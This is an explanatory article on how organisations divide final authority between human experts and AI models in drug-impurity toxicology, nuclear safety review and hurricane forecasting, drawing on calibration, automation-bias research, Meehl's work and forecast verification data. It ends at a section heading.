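# Human final say over AI decision support in high-stakes technical assessment

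## What the final say is and where it is used

In chemical safety, nuclear safety review, hazard forecasting and materials selection, AI systems now estimate risks, rank options and draft reports, while a human expert decides what to do with the results. The final say is the expert's authority to accept, change or reject a model's output before it takes effect. This authority establishes who is responsible for the decision, but whether the expert also catches the model's mistakes depends on how they use it.

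A toxicologist at a drug company might have to decide whether to accept an untested impurity in a new tablet. Patients will take the tablet every day for decades, and each daily dose contains 20 micrograms of the impurity, a chemical left over from manufacture. Two computer models predict from its structure that it is not a mutagen, meaning a chemical that causes mutations in DNA and may therefore cause cancer. If the toxicologist signs off, the 20 micrograms stay in the tablet. If she refuses, the company must either test the impurity in a laboratory or purify the drug until a daily dose contains no more than 1.5 micrograms of it, the usual limit for a suspected mutagen in long-term use.

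The tablet is invented, but the rules come from *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards. Under the guideline, two negative predictions are enough to treat an impurity as harmless, provided that one model applies rules written by chemists and the other is statistical. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) confirms that no further testing is warranted at doses up to 1 milligram a day. An expert may review any prediction "if warranted", so the default is to sign, and refusing requires a reason.

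### From data to signature

Both models are QSAR models, which predict a chemical's properties from its structure. Both are meant to predict the result of a laboratory test called the Ames test. As *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* explains, the test uses bacteria that cannot make the nutrient histidine. A mutagen causes mutations that restore this ability.

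These test results introduce error. Laboratories reproduce each other's Ames findings only about 85% of the time, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. They also usually call a result positive only if the chemical at least doubles the mutations seen in an untreated control. A chemical that raises mutations 1.9-fold, in a repeatable and dose-dependent way, is then recorded as negative, and a model trained on those records learns to classify it as safe.

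When nobody can observe a quantity, it has to be calculated or simulated. Toxicologists derived the 1.5-microgram limit, for example, by starting from doses that give tumours to half the animals in an experiment and extrapolating in a straight line down to a risk too small for any experiment to detect. Reactor and flood simulations also estimate quantities that cannot be observed. A wrong assumption at this stage affects every later figure, and readers cannot detect it from the figures alone.

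The model then adds its own errors, especially for a structure unlike those it learned from, which falls outside its applicability domain (the range of cases in which its makers have shown it to predict reliably). Errors can also come from retrieval, the step in which an AI system searches a collection and selects the documents its answer will rest on. ICH puts a search of databases and literature before any modelling, which makes sense because an Ames result overrules a prediction. If the search misses a published positive test, the toxicologist will weigh two predictions without knowing that a laboratory has already measured the result.

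*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety review, distinguishes a human signature at the end of an AI workflow from a substantive review of the analysis. A signature looks the same whether or not the signer reviewed the analysis, so it can fail as a check.

### What the expert receives, and the possible answers

Experts get three kinds of output from models. A risk estimate is a probability, or a probability range, for a harmful outcome, such as a 12% chance that an impurity is a mutagen. A candidate ranking is a list of options (compounds, sites, designs) ordered by a model's score, such as forty possible solvents with the least toxic at the top. Sorting into grades is similar to ranking but coarser. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried it on licence applications, using an AI tool to screen items into bins for a graded review.

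A drafted assessment is a text with its sources, ready for an expert to correct. The clearest examples come from nuclear work. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI tool use a project's engineering records to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a test facility in Idaho, assuming the facility would host a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Specialists judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft and expected such drafts to halve the effort of writing. This forecast rests on a single chapter, though the team also had to use gpt-4o, a model far behind today's best.

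The US Department of Energy's nuclear office intends to continue in this direction, with AI writing drafts and expert labour moving to "refinement and review", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes an AI assistant for plant operators that the company developed with industry bodies. The NRC's deputy chief AI officer says the technology is already shortening the regulator's reviews, as Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency has been replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026, so its AI policy appears under the new term.

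Whatever the output, the expert has five possible responses. For the impurity they look like this:

- Accept: sign it off as non-mutagenic.
- Change: keep the output but alter part of it, for instance by raising the risk estimate because a close chemical relative tested positive.
- Reject: treat the impurity as a suspected mutagen despite both predictions, and hold it to 1.5 micrograms.
- Ask for a test: order an Ames test and let the result decide.
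- Escalate: pass the case to someone with more knowledge or more authority.

An override is an expert's decision that departs from the model's advice. Rejecting the model's output is always an override, and changing it is one if the change alters the advice. Requesting a test or escalating the case leaves the matter open, so neither is an override until somebody decides against the model's advice.

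### Reading a risk estimate

Suppose the statistical model gives the impurity a 12% chance of being a mutagen. That number may reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more knowledge would not remove it. Bacteria mutate spontaneously, so two identical Ames plates will show different counts, and a chemical close to the twofold line may pass one day and fail the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or not knowing which model is right. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes an impurity with a fragment that appeared in none of the statistical model's training chemicals. Reviewers resolved most of the resulting uncertainty when they noticed that the drug itself, which differed from the impurity only by a non-reactive group, had already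 tested negative.

An expert has reason to look for another document or order a test when the uncertainty is epistemic, but can only leave a margin when it is aleatory.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability occur. Amberg and colleagues collected predictions and Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from company files, and part of their data allows a rough check of calibration. Among 1,415 chemicals with a score below 0.2 from the statistical model, 8.8% were mutagens, which is consistent with the scores. Among 339 with a score between 0.2 and 0.4, 17.1% were mutagens, slightly below the range, so the scores were too high. This is a slightly unfair test of the statistical model because all these chemicals were outside its applicability domain and had also received a negative result from the rule-based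 model, which will have filtered out some mutagens.

Good calibration does not make a model useful. In the same collection, 17.25% of the chemicals were mutagens, so a model that gave every chemical a 17.25% chance of being a mutagen would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish mutagens from the other chemicals.

That 17.25% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in the whole group before anyone looks at the model's output. It changes what a prediction is worth. When both models returned a negative, 8.1% of the chemicals were mutagens all the same, about one in twelve. (Some of these may be errors of the Ames test and not of the models.) Working back from the published counts, about 24% of the mutagens received two negatives, against 56% of the harmless chemicals. Now apply those rates to two other groups of 1,000 chemicals:

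| Base rate | Mutagens with two negatives | Harmless chemicals with two negatives | Chance that a chemical with two negatives is a mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 of 50 | 530 of 950 | 2% |
| 40% | 94 of 400 | 335 of 600 | 22% |

The models and their output are the same in both rows, but the risk in signing off is ten times higher in one than in the other. The calculation assumes that the models' error rates are the same in both groups, which will be only roughly true of real groups of chemicals. Even so, a toxicologist who knows that her company's process tends to produce reactive by-products has a reason to doubt two negative results, and neither model can supply that reason.

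### Following too readily, refusing too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should have prevented the error. One of the two types of mistake it causes is the error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Amberg and colleagues describe a case where this could easily happen. The rule-based model found no alert in an impurity, and the statistical model could not give a reliable prediction. But the impurity breaks down in water and releases hydrazoic acid, which shows evidence of mutagenicity. A reviewer who took the missing alert as clearance would not have considered how the impurity behaves in water.

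A person makes an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite already having evidence against it. For example, the toxicologist signs off on two negative predictions even though she has a positive Ames result in her file.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when the model is more accurate than the person. A toxicologist who once cleared a chemical that later proved mutagenic might begin to reject pairs of negative predictions on instinct. In the collection of Amberg and colleagues, someone who rejected all such pairs would have held back about eleven harmless chemicals for every mutagen caught. That could still be a sensible policy if missing a mutagen is far worse than running eleven extra Ames tests. It is aversion if she wrongly believes her instinct is more accurate than the models.

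A single decision seldom shows which of these applies. An expert who agrees with the model may have checked its output thoroughly or not at all, and one who overrides it may be acting on real knowledge or on irritation.

### Slow work with little feedback

Most research on automation bias concerns pilots, clinicians and weapons crews, who decide within seconds or minutes. Stein notes that a technical review in nuclear regulation can take months, and a licensing proceeding can take years. The extra time helps in some ways, because several people see the case and each has to give reasons in writing. But Stein expects slow work to cause other problems. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right. The submissions are too long to read in full, so reviewers are strongly tempted to rely on a tool meant to check them for completeness. Reviewers' skills fade, and each member of a team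 assumes that another has done the checking. Stein acknowledges that this forecast is based on analogy, since few regulators have used such tools at scale and direct evidence is therefore thin.

The larger difference is feedback. A pilot who trusts a faulty instrument usually finds out, but the toxicologist will not find out if she was wrong to sign. The 1.5-microgram limit corresponds to a theoretical one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime, a figure that ICH describes as highly hypothetical. More than a third of people develop cancer anyway, so 100,000 patients would have over 33,000 cases, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 150 either way. If the impurity is a mutagen after all, and risk rises in proportion to dose, the 20 micrograms she allowed would add about 13 cases. No follow-up of patients could detect 13 extra cases against that variation, so she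 cannot learn from outcomes whether she signs too easily.

Past cases offer limited help. New drugs involve new molecules, and about a quarter of the chemicals that Amberg and colleagues collected fell outside the applicability domain of at least one model. Past cases help reactor reviewers even less, because some designs have never been built.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms in process plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks were the difficult ones, and operators no longer had the routine work that had kept them in practice. Manual skill decays when people do not use it. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often,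 and they build such knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the effect. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies even more directly to the final say. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can judge which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also doubted the usual remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Sign-off forms may have the same weakness.

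In impurity review, the two models gave a clear and matching answer for 58% of the chemicals in the collection of Amberg and colleagues. If a company let the software settle those and sent only the remainder to its toxicologists, the toxicologists would review conflicting or indeterminate results and unfamiliar structures, and would seldom see an ordinary molecule for comparison. The Department of Energy's plan carries a similar risk for nuclear analysts, who may learn to judge safety chapters largely by writing them.

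Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on time pressure and does not carry over to an assessor who has three weeks. An operator who must take over a failing plant within minutes has no time to work out what state it is in. The assessor can go back to the documents, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The loss of practice is still a problem, and it leads to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But training may not solve the problem. Bainbridge described how a solution can enlarge the problem it is meant to solve, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea to the field's standard remedies, including training and written procedures.

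## Deciding whether the expert or the model should have the final say

An organisation that adopts one of these models has to settle, before the first case, whether the expert or the model has the final say. The law determines part of the answer, but less of it than many people assume.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains the most detailed rule. Companies that build systems the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be free to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular case. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

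Neither article requires a person to decide every case. A system may act by default as long as somebody competent can overrule it. But when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as lifts. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, water and gas, so it would probably cover a system that helps to run a nuclear plant. It does not include toxicity prediction for drug impurities, materials selection or weather forecasting. For most assessments of this kind, the field's own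 rules matter more than the Act.

In 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published non-binding guidance, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to judge an AI system by how much it does on its own and how serious a failure would be. By those criteria, a tool that drafts text for engineers to correct needs less scrutiny than one that acts on a reactor. The licence holder remains responsible for safety in both cases.

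### Four ways to divide authority

Within those limits, an organisation can choose among four arrangements. In the most familiar one, the expert decides with advice. The toxicologist reads both predictions, studies the file and reaches her own conclusion. She can use facts that neither model has, such as her company's tendency to produce reactive by-products, and everybody knows whose decision it was. But she has to spend time on every case, and she gets some cases wrong that a model had right.

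Alternatively, the model decides and the expert holds a veto. The ICH guideline comes close to this, since two negative predictions clear an impurity unless someone objects. Experts can then concentrate on exceptions and have to give a reason for each. The danger is that an impurity nobody looked at is cleared just like one that somebody checked. A company can limit the damage by making the veto one-way. The toxicologist may change "harmless" to "suspect", which leads at most to an unneeded test or purification, but she may not clear a chemical that the models flagged.

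The company can also divide cases by type, so that the expert and the model each decide the types on which they have the better record. It might let the software settle impurities on which both models agree clearly and send her the rest, though she would then get less practice on ordinary molecules. This requires a record for each type, and someone must be able to recognise a case's type before knowing the answer.

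Finally, a formula can average the two judgements. The toxicologist writes down her own estimate, say 30%, before she sees the model's 12%, and the formula returns 21%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and she cannot defer to the model's estimate because she has not seen it yet. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. However, she gives up the final say over the individual case unless the company lets her depart from the 21% in writing.

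### Accountability and accuracy

People defend human authority with two arguments that need different evidence.

One reason to give the expert the final say is accountability. Somebody has to explain the decision to a regulator, correct it if it was wrong and face the consequences if it was negligent. A model could not do any of this, even if it were more accurate than every toxicologist.

This argument supports less than it seems to, however. A head of toxicology who studies how often the rule "sign when both models are negative" fails, and then approves it, can take responsibility for the rule without judging each impurity. The argument also counts against arrangements in which the expert has no real chance to disagree. In a 2019 paper titled "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a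 crash. An analyst who has ten minutes to review a 400-page safety chapter takes the blame for any errors in it without being able to prevent them.

The other argument is that decisions will be more accurate if an expert makes them. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true in some fields but not others.

Some choices require more than an accurate prediction from the expert or the model. Even if a 12% chance of mutagenicity is exactly right, someone has to weigh the price of another test against the harm of a mistake to decide whether to run it.

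### Meehl's case for the formula

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl tested the accuracy claim for predictions about patients and prisoners, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. An expert can combine the facts of a case in her head, or a formula can combine them using weights taken from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

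Later research mostly supported this finding. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%, while the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

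Meehl and his followers gave fairly simple reasons for this. A formula returns the same answer for the same facts, while an expert's answer varies with fatigue and with the previous case. The formula's weights come from outcomes, but experts often never learn the outcome, so they keep relying on signs that predict nothing.

Meehl himself gave the strongest reply. Suppose a formula predicts, from long observation, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. An observer who knows that the professor broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula. No formula can include every fact that would overturn its prediction, and technical assessment has many such facts. One example is the impurity, described by Amberg and colleagues, that releases hydrazoic acid in water.

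Meehl accepted the example but doubted that it helped the experts' case. If they were good at spotting such exceptions, they would have won more of the comparisons. He suspected that they see too many exceptions, and that they lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones.

But in most of these studies the experts never saw the formula's answer, so they couldn't follow it in general and overrule it only rarely. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described an exception in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula detected brain impairment correctly in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working from the same data managed 58%. Clinicians who also saw the formula's conclusion reached 75%, which was still lower than if they had simply copied it.

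A second reply, which Meehl's evidence cannot rebut, is that a formula needs past cases with known outcomes, and there are none for a reactor design that nobody has built. Nobody can show whether the formula or the expert is better at judging such a design.

### What happens when people work with AI

The same pattern appears in research on modern AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. Each experiment scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is largely a test of giving the expert the final say.

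People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and -0.23 is a small effect by convention. So when the AI was the stronger of the two, adding a person usually made the results worse.

Who was better to begin with made the largest difference:

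| Condition | Combination against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | -0.23 |
| AI alone better than people alone | -0.54 |
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | -0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

The figure for creating content could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 effects, but the gap between creating and choosing is statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for drafting safety assessments, but less so for sorting impurities into harmless and suspect. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

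Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, whereas people who can barely detect a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

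Two things make the average harder to apply. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier, and as models improve, more tasks will move into the row where the AI alone is better, which has the largest losses. On the other hand, "the better of the two" is a demanding standard, because researchers learn which was better only after scoring everyone. A company without records does not know whether to rely on its toxicologist or its software, so the comparison with people alone may be more useful to it.

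Berger and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without hearing which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human-AI combination slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest it did worse (g = -0.17), though neither effect is clearly different from zero.

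The contrast was sharper where people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. There, the combination tended to gain with feedback (g = 0.30) but clearly lost without it (g = -0.31). This may be because explanations help only people who can find out whether explanations of that kind tend to accompany correct answers.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because the favourable figure rests on 24 effects and no study randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways. If the finding holds, it is encouraging for weather forecasters, who learn within days whether a predicted storm arrives. A toxicologist whose mistakes would go unnoticed among 33,000 ordinary cancers gets no such feedback unless her company arranges laboratory tests to provide it.

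### How a weaker expert can still add accuracy

The bird result may look odd, since the AI was the weaker partner there and still raised the score by nine points. The same thing can happen with a weaker expert. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 impurities and the toxicologist on 800, each judging alone, and a laboratory test later gives the true answer:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
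|---|---|---|
| Model right | 740 | 160 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The expert makes twice as many errors as the model. But she is right on 60 impurities that the model gets wrong, so a referee who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would get 960 right. Those 60 impurities are the room for complementarity, where expert and model together do better than the better of the two alone.

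To improve on the model, she has to override it selectively. They disagree on 220 impurities, of which the model is right on 160 and she is right on 60. If she overrides the model on all 220, the total correct falls to 800, the same as if she worked alone. If she flips a coin each time, she can expect to correct 30 of the model's errors and introduce 80 new ones, for a total of 850. Suppose instead that she can tell when she has real knowledge, and overrides on 45 of the 60 cases where she is right and only 32 of the 160 where the model is right. The total is then 913, which is 13 more than the model gets alone. That gain takes good judgement, and a little carelessness would erase it.

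The company can benefit without that judgement if it can pay to send all 220 disagreements to the laboratory. If the test is reliable, the only remaining errors are the 40 cases where both the expert and the model were wrong, compared with 100 errors for the model alone. The expert's opinion is then useful for identifying which cases to test, even though it is a poor basis for the final decision.

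None of this works if she gets every case wrong that the model gets wrong. With the same totals, the table would read 800 and 100 in the top row and 0 and 100 in the bottom row. Every override would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one. An expert trained on the same Ames data as the model, and taught the same structural warning signs, could repeat nearly all of the model's errors.

The same reasoning applies to averaging numbers. Let the model's typical error be *a*, the expert's *b*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. If neither is biased, the squared error of a simple average is (*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 4. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 12, the average's typical error is 7.8 if the errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 10.7, which is worse than the model alone. Averaging beats the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.65. Giving more weight to the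 model, which is more accurate here, raises that limit to 0.83.

### Hurricane forecasts, scored on the same storms

Laboratory experiments mostly use short tasks, and many use participants with no special training. Hurricane forecasting is a harder test. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issue an official forecast every six hours for each storm's position and strongest winds, up to five days ahead. After the season, the centre scores the official forecasts and the models' forecasts against what the storms did.

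In 2025 the centre used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Each cell below shows the average error of the official forecast, followed by DeepMind's. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual centre of the storm, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed, in knots.

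| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific track | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / 34.8 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 14.1 / 13.5 | 46.7 / 42.0 | 10.1 / 12.8 |
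| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead on Atlantic tracks slight, which seems to understate it. From one to three days ahead, its error was 15 to 18% smaller than the forecasters'. In the eastern Pacific, it had no advantage on the first day but led by 27% at four days. The forecasters predicted intensity better at every range in the Pacific, and the two were about even in the Atlantic.

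The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available. Five days ahead, it covers 59 Atlantic forecasts, but the effective sample is smaller because successive forecasts of one storm share much of their error.

The official forecasters also had DeepMind's forecasts as guidance, along with several other models and aircraft measurements from inside the storm. Comparing them with DeepMind alone therefore cannot show how well they would have done unaided. Their access to DeepMind's forecasts makes their track result look worse, because they could have matched the model by copying it, and departing from it made their forecasts less accurate on average.

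Nobody could have known this in the summer of 2025. The model had no operational record, and some AI forecasts did not reliably arrive on time. It is sensible for specialists to give a new model limited weight, even if its forecasts turn out to be right.

In the Pacific, a formula called the corrected consensus (HCCA) predicted intensity nearly as well as the forecasters did. HCCA weights several models by their past performance and adjusts for their known biases. Its average intensity error was within one knot of the official error at every range. In the Atlantic, the official forecast was more accurate than HCCA, with an average error of 14.6 knots at three days compared with 17.7. Some of that advantage may have come from DeepMind, whose error at that range was also 14.6 knots.

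### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

By 2026 the forecasters knew how good the model was, but their track forecasts were still less accurate than the model's. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled forecast errors for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's track error was as much as 30% smaller than the official one at five days. DeepMind and the official forecast were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

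Isaias struck Florida on 9 October. It was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026). Physics-based models, which solve equations for atmospheric motion, predicted landfall further west than the AI models, which learn patterns from past weather. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued on the morning before landfall, explained that the official track leaned on DeepMind and HCCA, the center's best track guidance that year.

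That was a good choice. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. The official forecast that morning put landfall near the Alabama border, roughly 55 nautical miles to the west, which is close to the usual error at that range. The main physics-based systems did far worse. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported that their track errors were more than double the five-year average and that they put landfall at least a day too late. DeepMind's forecast came closest to the landfall point, and three days ahead it was within a few hours of the correct time.

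In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the centre's director, Michael Brennan, says the forecasters' official blended forecast predicted the intensity of Isaias better than DeepMind did.

The experts mostly followed the model on Isaias, so it is not a case of the model outperforming them. They contributed by deciding which guidance to trust when the two families of models pointed to different states. Weighting all the models equally would have moved the forecast west, towards the wrong people.

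The centre claims more for its official forecast than its figures support. Wallace Hogsett, then its science and operations officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. For Atlantic tracks in 2025, that was false at every range up to four days. He also said that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors. This is a better argument for continuing to blend them, but it supports blending by a formula as much as by a forecaster.

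The best argument for the forecasters' authority is the steadiness of their forecasts, rather than their average error. A model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, and a county cannot order an evacuation at noon and cancel it at six. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track error overall, but they jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 notes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

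On these figures, dividing the decisions by type looks better than leaving them all to either the forecasters or the models. DeepMind's track would be the default, and a blend would supply the intensity. Forecasters would smooth out the jumps and turn the result into warnings about wind and flooding. They would still have a veto, but a forecaster who wanted to move the track would have to explain what DeepMind had missed.

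### Comparisons that go out of date

Whether the expert or the model performs better may change from one year to the next. DeepMind's hurricane model had no operational record at the start of the 2025 season, yet it beat the official track forecast at most lead times that season. Lowry told Meszaros that developers update AI models within months or even weeks, but update physics-based models once a year at best.

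In 2025, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm intensity less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms would have. Local 10 reported that in August 2026 the developers added a correction, which cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season. At first the correction applied only to the model's single forecasts, not to the sets of forecasts that specialists prefer. Even so, an organisation that had ruled out the model because of its 2025 record would have reason to reconsider.

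If the expert and the model are equally accurate, as the official forecast and DeepMind roughly were on Atlantic intensity, neither is redundant. Two equally good forecasts are ideal to average if their errors differ, but average scores don't show whether they do. The hurricane specialists had already seen DeepMind's forecasts, so their errors probably overlap with the model's more than an independent forecaster's would.

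### A procedure for assigning the final say

An organisation can work through the choice as follows.

1. Check whether the law or the guidance for the field demands a human decision, or only the power to overrule.
2. Write down whether the expert's authority is there for accountability, for accuracy or for both. If it is only for accountability, a veto may be enough, or a named person who answers for the rule.
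3. Collect past cases with known outcomes, and have the expert and the model judge each one without seeing the other's answer. For impurities, Ames results can serve as the outcome.
4. Count the cases in the two-by-two table, separately for each type of case.
5. Choose the arrangement from the cell in which only the expert was right.
6. Set a date to repeat the count, within a year if the model is changing quickly.

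If the cell in step 5 is nearly empty, there is good reason to let the model decide, with a one-way veto for the expert in rare "broken leg" cases, where she knows a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account. If the cell is well filled and she can say in advance which cases belong there, she should decide. If she can't, averaging her judgment with the model's or testing the cases where they disagree will use her knowledge better than letting her override the model. If most of the cell comes from one type of case, such as chemicals that break down in water, she should decide cases of that type.

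A reliable count needs more cases than people expect. With the error rates in the example above, 100 impurities would put about six in the decisive cell, and chance would typically move that number by two or three. With 1,000 impurities, the number would be about 60, give or take eight. A company with 100 cases can tell whether its expert ever catches what the model misses, but not whether she does so often enough to outweigh her own mistakes.

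Step 3 is impossible for a new reactor design, so the engineers have no measured accuracy for either the expert or the model. They have to choose on the basis of accountability instead. That favors having the expert decide with the model's advice, even though nobody has shown that she is more accurate than the model.

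## Judging how far data and simulation support a risk estimate

Even without a track record for a new reactor design, an engineer can find out what a model's risk estimate rests on, and so can a toxicologist with a single impurity to judge. It saves work to check an estimate in the order in which errors enter it:

1. What did somebody measure, on what material, and how accurately?
2. What did somebody simulate, and with which assumptions?
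3. Did a model learn from measurements or from a simulator's output?
4. Does the case lie inside the model's applicability domain?
5. Have the model's probabilities matched what happened in cases like this one?
6. What does the stated range leave out?

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) sets out guidance for chemical regulators on assessing QSAR models. Assessors check, in sequence, the input, the applicability domain, the reliability of the prediction and its fitness for the purpose. They repeat these checks for each prediction because "even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions".

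Piir, Sild and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on applicability of data-driven machine learning computational new approach methodologies*, reviewed 274 articles on toxicity models and found that 61% gave too little detail for anyone else to run the model.

### From measurements through a simulator

Suppose a steel vessel in a planned test reactor must stay below 600 °C if the cooling pumps stop. Engineers have measured how much heat the fuel gives off and how well the steel conducts it. The rest of the estimate comes from a simulator, which solves heat-flow equations and predicts that the vessel will reach 450 °C.

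The measurements are uncertain, so the predicted temperature is too. To measure this uncertainty, the engineers run the simulator many times, each time drawing a random value for each input from the range that the measurements allow. The share of runs in which the temperature exceeds 600 °C is the estimated probability of failure.

If the result changes roughly in proportion to each input, analysts can calculate the combined uncertainty by hand. Suppose uncertainty in the fuel's heat typically moves the result by 30 degrees either way, and uncertainty in the steel moves it by 40. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined typical error is √(30² + 40²) = 50 degrees. The limit is 150 degrees away, or three typical errors, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing it is 0.0013.

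But if one badly adjusted instrument produced both measurements, the errors may move together and add up to 70 degrees. The chance of passing the limit is then 0.016, twelve times as high as with independent errors. The increase comes entirely from the assumption about how the errors are related, with the vessel and simulator unchanged. A summary page may not mention that assumption, so the reviewer should ask for it.

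### Fast substitutes for slow simulators

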